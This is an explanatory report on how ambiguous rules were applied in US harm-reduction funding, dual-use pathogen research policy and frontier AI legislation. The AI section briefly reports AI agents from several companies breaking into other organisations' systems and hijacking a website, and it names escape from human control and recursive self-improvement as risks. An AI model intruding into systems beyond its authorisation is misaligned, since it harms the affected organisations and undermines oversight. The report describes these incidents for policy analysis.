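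Test strips seemed to have an even firmer basis. On 1 December 2025 Trump signed a law that allowed states and tribes to spend their federal opioid grants on access to the strips. The Senate had passed it unanimously. In May 2026 the Office of Senator Rosen (2026) published a letter in which 11 senators accused the administration of defying Congress's clear intent. A House letter from the Office of Representative Panetta (2026) went further and said Congress had mandated the strips. That overstates the law, which said only that grants "may" pay for them. The Congressional Research Service's *The SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Reauthorization Act of 2025* adds that the law itself provided no money.

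A footnote in SAMHSA's second letter also makes an ambiguous exception to the ban on test strips. The ban does not apply to professionals who use them in their work, "or as specifically authorized by the program statute". The December law seems to be such a statute, in which case states could still use their opioid grants to give strips to people who take drugs. But in their letters, the lawmakers treat the funding as gone, and Faces and Voices of Recovery knew of no legal challenge by 11 May. A cautious grant recipient is unlikely to rely on the footnote if a mistake could mean repaying the money.

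In early May, the White House's drug control strategy called test strips "an important tool that should be legal", according to Axios' *Trump administration revamps addiction treatment playbook* (2026). When Axios asked about the apparent contradiction with SAMHSA's guidance, the health department replied that the guidance did not apply to certain professionals. The two documents are compatible, because the government can make something legal without paying for it. But a faction that had accepted "important tool" as a promise of support would have received very little.

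### A hidden dispute or a change of government

The general dispute over supplies for drug users predates Trump's order. The 2008 Canadian paper includes both sides of it, and nearly a decade before the order Congress was already paying for needle programmes but not for the needles. The change of president in January 2025 explains why SAMHSA dropped the "harm reduction" label, and perhaps why it was willing to reconsider everything associated with it.

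Neither explanation fits the test strips well. The 2025 letter named them, so ambiguous wording could not have hidden a disagreement about whether they were on the list. The same administration funded them and then stopped, so the change of president cannot explain the reversal by itself. Many Republicans had long argued that harm reduction promotes addiction, but that was an objection to the idea in general, and Republican senators had just let the test strip clause pass without a vote against it. On the available record, the dispute over this particular measure looks new.

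The executive order allowed officials to decide in 2025 that a test strip does more than "only facilitate" drug use, and in 2026 that it facilitates drug use all the same. Art Kleinschmidt, who signed the first letter, left the agency in December 2025, and Christopher Carroll signed the second. The change of decision-maker may explain the reversal, but nobody has published evidence that it does. SAMHSA was also in some disorder. In January 2026 it cancelled $2 billion in grants and restored them the next day, so a change in its guidance may not reflect carefully considered policy.

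Dropping the label therefore protected naloxone but not test strips. Listing the strips by name did not protect them either, because the agency that wrote the list could rewrite it. Congress had also named the strips in law, but it had only permitted funding for them, not required it. In Switzerland, by contrast, the federal government, Parliament and the voters had all endorsed the policy, and insurers had to pay for its most controversial treatment.

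### What programme records add

The UN votes of 2024 and 2026 recorded which governments would accept the term "harm reduction". Programme records can show what was bought, who received it and when it stopped. The Zurich syringe count and the methadone figures show that Swiss officials changed their practice. Similar records can also show how little a permission has achieved. Markey's letter, for example, cites a study that found needle programmes in only about 13% of US counties.

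They can also show who bears the cost of a decision. *'A Hard Time' as Federal Cuts Hobble Efforts To Stop Overdoses* (Sisk, 2026) describes ekiM for Change, a volunteer group in North Carolina that had received a little more than $15,000 a year from SAMHSA to buy test strips. Its 81-year-old director, Diannee Carden Glenn, now pays for its work out of her Social Security and other retirement income, with occasional donations. Federal accounts would show that the spending had stopped but not that the service continued, so anyone who relied on them alone would overestimate how quickly the April letter changed what drug users receive.

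After an HIV outbreak infected 235 people in rural Indiana in 2015, the state reversed its ban on needle programmes and the outbreak subsided. A later modelling study estimated that having clean needles available from the start would have prevented 90% of the infections. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, so it does not establish how many infections the needles would have prevented.

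Comparing countries is harder still. Switzerland had a heroin epidemic, while Americans face fentanyl and a changing mixture of animal sedatives. Switzerland is small and rich, with health insurance that covers treatment. Even within Europe, the share of people with serious opioid problems who receive methadone or a similar medicine ranges from about 10% in Latvia to 80–100% in Spain, according to *Characteristics and comorbidities of patients on opioid agonist therapy in Switzerland*. A country with few needle exchanges and many methadone patients could have fewer deaths than one with many exchanges and few patients, whatever either government calls its policy.

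Timing also makes the effects of these programmes hard to measure. Effective HIV drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, just as Switzerland was expanding its services, so they account for some of the fall in deaths from AIDS. In the United States, Becker's Behavioral Health's *White House outlines drug control strategy* (2026) reports that overdose deaths fell by 20.6% in 2025, before SAMHSA stopped paying for the strips. Supporters of the cut may say that any further fall shows the strips were unnecessary, and opponents will blame the cut for any rise. A fairer test would compare states that replace the lost money against states that don't, and allow for how fast deaths were already falling in each.

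## Dual-use research rules in laboratories and funding agencies

SAMHSA could reverse its position on test strips because it controlled the grants that paid for them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has similar power over biologists. Since 2004, American scientists and officials have argued about which experiments on microbes the government should review, fund or forbid. They have tried to settle this with a broad term, exact lists and, most recently, a ban.

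### A term that suited both sides

Research that explains how a disease spreads can help doctors stop it, and may also help an attacker cause it. "Dual-use research of concern" is the official term for work where the risk of misuse seems unusually serious. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the idea to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, known as the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee, writing after the anthrax attacks of 2001, recommended reviews for seven kinds of "experiments of concern". A new panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, defined the full term in 2007 as research that might reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

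Scientists who feared censorship could accept the definition of "dual-use research of concern" because it excluded nearly all of biology. The words "of concern" meant that a study should be reviewed, not prohibited, and the first reviewers would usually be other scientists. Security officials gained an acknowledgement that well-meant, openly published work could help an attacker, and a procedure for identifying such work. Neither side had to give way on censorship, because the definition left open what should happen to a study that concerned reviewers.

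### Bird flu and the first lists

That question arose in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals. In December the advisory board asked two journals to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it recommended publishing both in full, unanimously in one case and by 12 votes to 6 in the other. The board had written the definition, and its members hardly disagreed about whether the research was of concern, but they did disagree about what to do with it.

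Flu researchers voluntarily halted dual-use work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In March 2012, the government had adopted a more exact test, which required special review only for research that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying this research. A biosafety officer could quickly check whether a laboratory used a listed agent, but deciding whether an experiment fell into one of the seven categories still took judgement.

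The list included no coronavirus. In October 2014, the government separately paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. A 2017 policy replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews of projects likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen".

By this time people usually called the disputed work "gain-of-function" research. To a molecular biologist the term can mean any routine technique for altering an organism to learn what a gene does, but in politics it came to mean deliberately making a pathogen more dangerous. Gillum and colleagues describe it as a catchall that has added to public confusion and polarisation, especially since the argument over the origins of Covid.

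The disagreement is partly about facts. Defenders of the riskier experiments argue that, when done with strict precautions, they reveal how viruses evolve and help in designing vaccines. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others reply that the risk of an accident is unacceptable even with those precautions, and that safer methods, such as less hazardous substitutes, could provide many of the same benefits. Virologists object that substitutes often don't behave like the real virus. Better evidence about substitutes might narrow that part of the dispute, but it would do less to settle how large a benefit would justify a very small chance of starting a pandemic.

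### The broader policy of 2024

Covid exposed a weakness in the 2017 policy, which concentrated on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's advisers wanted reviews to cover less deadly pathogens too, since Covid had a low fatality rate but was contagious enough to devastate the world.

Before the White House published a new policy in May 2024, opinion was divided roughly into two camps. SEJ's *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research* describes researchers who thought the government had been too lax, some of whom wanted an independent agency to decide about risky experiments. Others feared that new rules would stifle useful work. The policy gave something to each camp. It replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and covered threats to crops and livestock, according to ASCP's *White House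 Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). But it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

The policy also used a new label, "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", because "gain of function" was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch, who had criticised the old rules for years, gave the new ones an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that they were "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways".

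### The people who would have had to apply it

Biosafety officers found the policy much less clear than Lipsitch had. In October 2024, seven months before the policy was due to take effect, Gillum, Knight and Vogel held a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, for 45 people. Most managed biosafety or compliance at universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories, and some were researchers. The organisers invited them through professional networks, seeking a mix of jobs, regions and types of institution. They randomly assigned participants to small groups, which held 16 discussions, and brought everyone together for two more. They then sorted more than 200,000 words of anonymous transcript by theme.

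Most participants seem to have supported the policy's purpose, which they called its "spirit". One, who had served on an intelligence panel, said the risk was real but hard to explain outside a classified setting. Most wanted a better policy rather than none.

Participants could not tell what the policy covered. One asked how anyone should define "directly" in the phrase "could be directly misapplied", which echoed the 2007 definition. Another said that university laboratories constantly change which hosts or tissues a microbe can infect, and that applying the policy to every such change in the common bacterium *E. coli* would create a great deal of work. That participant guessed that officials "really meant" changes affecting humans, but admitted that the text contained no such limit.

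Participants were no surer what they would have to do after identifying a risky project. The policy required a risk mitigation plan, which might mean using a different organism, restricting publication or abandoning the research. It provided for inspections but did not specify who would carry them out or how often. One institution did not know whether it would have to review 200 existing projects. On a related policy about orders for synthetic DNA, a participant had asked a White House office for the guidance it had promised. The office replied that there would be none and asked what institutions had done instead. Institutions had to work out what the rules meant by applying them, as some English health managers had done with "prevention".

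Even the policy's scope confused people. One participant complained that it was entirely about humans, and Gillum and colleagues repeat that it excluded animal and plant pathogens. But an expert quoted by Zimmer and Mueller in 2024 singled out its emphasis on plants and animals as significant. The complaint may be fair about the policy's pandemic category, which concerned human disease, but it does not fit the policy as a whole.

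The workshop is good evidence that intelligent, experienced people could read the text in different ways. It is weaker evidence of how many would have, because the participants came by invitation and nobody counted how many held each opinion. It also could not show what would have happened in practice. Funding agencies had not yet issued their guidance, and Donald Trump rescinded the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. Some of the confusion might have cleared up within a few months of use.

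Several participants understood why officials had avoided exact definitions. Wolinetz (2024) had told the Senate that summer that policy seldom moves as fast as science, which is a reason for flexible oversight. One participant in Reno called the choice a "weird stalemate" because people need a list of agents for guidance, but once they have one, anything outside it is "automatically okay".

### The paused projects of 2025

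Trump rescinded the 2024 policy through Executive Order 14292, which also changed the label again, this time to "dangerous gain-of-function research". The new label suggests that someone has already examined the research and judged it dangerous, whereas "of concern" implied only that a project needed a closer look.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) quotes the order's definition, which covers research that enhances an infectious agent or toxin, seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, and could have "significant societal consequences". Those outcomes closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, but the order dropped that policy's list of agents. On 18 June NIH announced it would suspend all projects meeting the definition and terminate those in certain foreign countries. It gave grant holders 12 days to report any project it had missed, and refused to consider exceptions.

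NIH leaders asked staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the branch that funds most of this work, to identify projects that might meet the definition. The staff drew up a list, then removed projects they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list, and NIH paused the projects on it.

NIH defended the pause in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said that staff had "inappropriately" made an assessment that was not theirs to make, that the pause was temporary, and that the government would make a final decision on each project under a later policy. There is a reasonable case for this position, because officials who want to know whether an agency has been funding dangerous work may not want the people who funded it to shorten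 the list.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, gave a very different account. It reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis by its own count. NIH had flagged 12 of those under the outcome concerning resistance to treatment. But the group said most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium already resists drugs, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some were trying to weaken it. It also cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe, and a letter in which he flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

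The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about who had the authority to interpret the order. NIH's notice weakens its case slightly because it announced suspensions for projects "meeting the definition", which nobody can identify without some assessment. The White House described the order as suspending "potential" cases, which supports Memoli's reading, but this description came a year after the event.

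The pause also lasted much longer than "temporary" suggests. In late July 2026, 40 projects were still waiting, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a report in the journal Science that Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) republished in Chinese. Scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous new epidemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some paused projects studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and did not work directly with a pathogen. Pausing a harmless project for a month does little damage, but a laboratory may lose its staff if the pause lasts a year.

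The argument about tuberculosis seems to be new. Earlier disputes over gain-of-function research mostly concerned influenza and coronaviruses, and the 2012 list of agents did not include the tuberculosis bacterium. Research on the bacterium became disputed because the order kept the listed outcomes but dropped the list of agents to which they had been limited.

### The ban of July 2026

The permanent replacement arrived 14 months later, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based" approach to a "risk-based" one, although it keeps a list of seven outcomes:

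- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing the hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

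Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The 2025 order omitted the word "negative", so, read literally, it might have covered an experiment that led to a cure. According to a footnote, the first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

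Research that only "could potentially" lead to a listed outcome, with the same kind of consequences, is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after a review. The lead scientist first decides whether the project might qualify and states the conclusion in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund it, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single national body reviews both, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency. In a declared emergency, or for national security, an agency head can ask for a review within 30 days.

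The ban applies to federal money. Institutions that receive it must also look for this kind of research among their privately funded projects and report it every year, but stopping that research would take further legislation. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

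### Where judgement remains

The policy addresses some of the complaints from Reno. For example, it defines a risk mitigation plan as changes to the experiment that ensure no banned research takes place, together with safeguards such as restricted laboratory access. But the definition adds that a plan is not a way to allow "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Elsewhere, the policy requires scientists to follow their risk mitigation plan when they do this same research after the national body has reviewed it. Presumably the changes are meant to make a potentially dangerous experiment safe, but a university lawyer could reasonably want that confirmed.

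The line between the ban and the review is also hard to find. It depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" of an outcome, which the policy does not define, and research that "could potentially" produce one. Under a related definition, an experiment can "have the potential" for an outcome only if relevant experts consider that outcome more than a remote possibility. This helps a little, but experts may still disagree about how remote the possibility is.

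The policy also includes a test of consequences, and defines "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with "substantially" negative effects on something important, such as public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. "Substantially" is no more precise than "significant", but the examples are more useful. They include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. But several smaller effects, which may include effects on tourism, hunting or fishing, can also add up to significant ones.

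Suppose a laboratory wants to know how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug. One reviewer might think the work could produce a more resistant strain and that an outbreak would overwhelm hospitals. Another might point out that such strains already exist, the disease spreads slowly, and the aim is to find a better drug. Both would be using the policy correctly, because a footnote requires them to weigh possible benefits to medicine against possible harm but doesn't specify how much weight to give either.

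The penalties encourage scientists to report too much. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned research can lose current grants and up to five years of future ones, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that declare projects safe. Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal money and thinks a project that looks safe has a 2% chance of bringing the full penalty. Its expected loss is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. If the project is worth $200,000 a year, a three-month review delays about $50,000 of work. The laboratory should therefore ask for a review even though it is 98% sure it doesn't need one, or it could avoid the problem by studying something else.

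A single reviewing body should make decisions more consistent across institutions, though not necessarily better. Matland's theory predicts that local coalitions will decide what an ambiguous rule on a divisive subject means, and one participant in Reno expected institutions A and B to apply the same text quite differently. Under the new policy, local scientists and committees still make the first judgement, but doubtful cases go to that body, and the White House must approve every agency's plan.

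### Guidance and reactions

Agencies had 90 days to set up the national body and 120 days to send guidance to research institutions. Both deadlines had passed by late November 2026, whether counted from 20 July, the date on the policy, or 28 July, when the government released it. As of early December, neither the body nor NIH's guidance appears to be public. Each department has 180 days, until the second half of January 2027, to complete its own implementation guidance. Institutions must have their committees and training in place by the same time, so they may have very little time to read the guidance first.

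The delay matters most to the scientists whose work NIH stopped in 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps their projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Cobb (2026) reads it the same way in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of scientific societies. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed extending the agency's general biosafety rules to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions may soon have two new sets of rules to interpret.

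NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed what the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes his view that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". He also argued that agencies would no longer review their own work, which is partly true. A national body will review the doubtful cases, but the agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and the agencies make the final funding decisions. A critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap the body would fill and who would choose its members.

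Scientific societies did not oppose oversight in principle, but they objected to the wording. ASM (2026), which represents microbiologists, supported a robust review process but called the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American standards. In the US, he wanted the government to fund better facilities and training rather than risk banning useful research.

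The immunologist Gigi Gronvall was harsher, saying in a Science report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research of all kinds. According to Huxiu's version of the same report, she added that scientists often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it.

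Lipsitch's reaction is more telling because he has long wanted stricter rules. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he cautiously supported the 2025 order. A year later he told Science that the new policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". People who want tight controls have as much reason to dislike vague rules as people who want few controls, since a lenient official can use the same wording to approve almost anything.

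### What the lists settled

The government has used lists of agents and lists of experimental outcomes, and has changed the agent lists much more.

| Policy | Agents covered | Research covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven kinds of experiment | Review, and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Pathogens likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | Work likely to create an enhanced version | Review before funding |
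| 2024 (never took effect) | Broad categories | Listed outcomes, and more dangerous pandemic pathogens | Review, strictest for pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, if the consequences could be significant | A funding ban, with review of potential cases |

The list of 15 agents ended one kind of dispute, because nobody needed a committee to decide whether a laboratory worked with a listed agent. A participant in Reno remembered even the 2017 rules as "more clear-cut" than what followed. But the list omitted coronaviruses, so people who thought it was too short had a point, and they had to campaign for a longer one or for a different policy.

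Removing the list shifted the debate again, from which agents to include to how severe the consequences must be. The old list had omitted tuberculosis, which spared useful research from delay, and coronaviruses, which left a real danger for other rules to address. A policy that covers every agent includes both, so its success depends on reviewers who can tell the two cases apart. In 2025, NIH's leaders and staff could not agree on how to do this, or on whether the staff should try.

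The workshop participants had asked for real cases, each with an explanation of what made it worrying, as a middle ground between a list and a general definition. The 2026 policy could eventually provide these, because the national body must publish a report on its recommendations every year. If the body explains why it approved one tuberculosis project and rejected another, scientists who disagree about gain-of-function research in general can compare those decisions with their own work, much as lawyers use earlier judgments. But the body may omit anything that could compromise national security, research security or commercial confidentiality, and it may be least willing to describe the cases that scientists find hardest to judge.

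## AI bills and orders that drew support from opposed camps

American rules for the most advanced AI systems, often called frontier models, have to satisfy at least four camps. The present-harms camp wants companies to answer for harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and chatbots that endanger children. The catastrophic-risk camp wants to prevent disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The innovation camp fears that regulation will slow American companies and help China. The national security camp wants the government to know early what a model can do, and to keep adversaries from using it.

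These camps cut across the parties. In September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That same week, John Kennedy, another Republican, was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Democrats were also divided. In 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California took the unusual step of opposing a Democratic state senator's AI safety bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

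### Cooperation without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended that near-term and long-term AI researchers use Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements for disputes that nobody can resolve soon but that hold up an urgent practical decision. They suggested norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and the use of AI to monitor or manipulate people as possible subjects. On the last of these, both groups could support the same limits, though one might fear surveillance by today's companies and the other a future regime that uses AI to make its values permanent.

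Stix and Maas think a public quarrel in 2003 lost nanotechnology researchers a chance to influence policy, whereas scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A few cases chosen as illustrations can't show how often unity works. Stix and Maas acknowledge that AI may change in ways that expose a disagreement nobody examined, and that the partners can't know in advance where their agreement will break down. A quick agreement may also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. They think the worst outcome would be agreement on a principle too broad to require anything, such as "responsible AI development", instead of a certification scheme with specified tests. The partners would then have stopped arguing about their principles without gaining a policy.

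Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, doubt that the two groups can cooperate as equals. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works on the present effects of AI, they criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. On a longtermist calculation, reducing the chance of losing a future of a trillion lives by one in a million counts as much as saving a million lives, which is more than almost anything a government could do for people alive today. Loi and his colleagues conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while such calculations dominate.

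Their objection matters most when the groups compete for the same money or the same legislator's time, because the calculation would always favour the same side. It matters less when both groups want the same measure, such as an audit, because legislators can require it without ranking the reasons for it. The objection also applies to only one school of thought within the catastrophic-risk camp, since people can want to survive the next decade without holding any theory about the distant future.

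A year later, American groups from several camps signed a joint letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published on 16 September. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In explaining their reasons, all of them endorsed a sentence about "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". But they left the content of the standards open, so whoever writes the standards would have to settle the harder dispute.

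### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required the developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them if a model caused a disaster. Its full name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, included words that could appeal to almost every camp, but the bill still met a bitter fight. The legislature passed it in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

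On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). SB 1047 used the same computing threshold, so Newsom's objection that it covered only the largest models also applies to SB 53 and cannot fully explain his veto.

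The obligations on developers had changed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the main provisions: large developers must publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risks, they must report certain safety incidents, and whistleblowers inside the companies get some protection. The requirement for outside auditors had been dropped. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, July 2025) notes that Wiener had also drawn on advice from experts convened by Newsom. The experts' motto was "trust, but verify", which lets companies emphasise the trust and critics the verification. In practice, companies would design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would check their claims.

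Late amendments narrowed SB 53 further. A committee analysis from the California Assembly describes several of them:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protections.
- Companies could escape punishment for a false statement if they had made it reasonably and in good faith.
- Some kinds of incident would count only if they actually caused harm.

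*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. The Assembly's analysis lists civil society groups, labour, AI safety groups and the AI company Anthropic as supporters of SB 53. OpenAI and others in the industry remained opposed. The bill thus united the present-harms and catastrophic-risk camps with one major developer, but did not win over the innovation camp as a whole.

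### The first incidents under SB 53

The law had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover later incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

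Ambiguous wording does not seem to have caused this gap. The amendment that limited some reports to incidents causing harm was on the record before the final vote, and it probably explains why the state received no official notice. Those who wanted broader reporting had lost that argument in 2025, and did not first discover in 2026 that others understood the words differently. An exact text can also postpone a dispute if one side accepts a narrow measure and hopes to widen it later.

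That widening has begun, at least on paper. Wiener says Newsom should have signed the original bill. A spokesperson for the governor replied that the state had always meant to update SB 53 as threats changed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

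His administration went further in November. It recommended that the state set minimum standards, require independent tests throughout a model's development and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Most of these recommendations would presumably need new legislation.

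There is much less evidence about how officials are applying SB 53 to ordinary cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, discusses which companies the law should cover, how detailed their plans must be and how to sort reports of incidents. These choices will determine what the law means in practice. One of the writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another now works at Anthropic, which has to comply with the law. So few people have expertise in this field that the body interpreting the law and the companies recruit from the same small group. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's early decisions may influence theirs.

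### Agreeing what to stop

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The House had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Senate negotiators had tied their version to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians and children, led the effort to delete it after a compromise with the Texas Republican Ted Cruz collapsed. Republican governors opposed the ban because it infringed on states' rights, Democrats because it threatened consumer protections, and safety groups because Congress had passed no frontier AI law of its own.

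This was a nearly pure case of Sunstein's agreement on an outcome, because deleting a clause means the same thing to everyone. Although 99 senators could accept the deletion that night, the vote doesn't show that all of them wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz had championed the ban and still voted to remove it, presumably because he was going to lose anyway.

The bipartisan agreement to stop one ban on state AI laws also did not settle what a national law should contain, or whether the parties would agree about another ban. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*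 (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought it would do more harm than good because it blocked so many state laws.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser.

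The signatories agreed on a prohibition but left nearly every decision about it to an interpreting body that does not exist. Someone would have to decide when a system counts as superintelligent, how many scientists make a consensus and whether a poll shows strong support. A signatory who might expect a research programme to meet the conditions within ten years and one who might hope that nobody ever meets them could both sign without giving anything up. A year later, Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on the proposals from Sanders, Kennedy or Hawley. A bill would also force the signatories to choose a definition, which the statement let them avoid.

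### Two meanings of "voluntary"

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order's text ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The Brennan Center (2026) saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's opposition to regulation with its fears about national security. The order could appeal to the innovation camp because participation was voluntary, and to the national security camp because it sought early access for the government.

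The compromise held for ten days, until the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June. OpenAI then had to wait for the government's approval too, as Lee (2026) describes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The company called this the best way to obtain wider access but did not want it to become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

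Critics with very different politics described the result in nearly the same words. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The Foundation's writer had predicted this result when Trump signed the order.

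They do not all want the same remedy. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that an administration that can delay a model's release could extract concessions from the company and eventually restrict speech. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model but objects to an arbitrary decision made after release. A clear licensing law would satisfy Transformer's objection but strengthen the Institute's.

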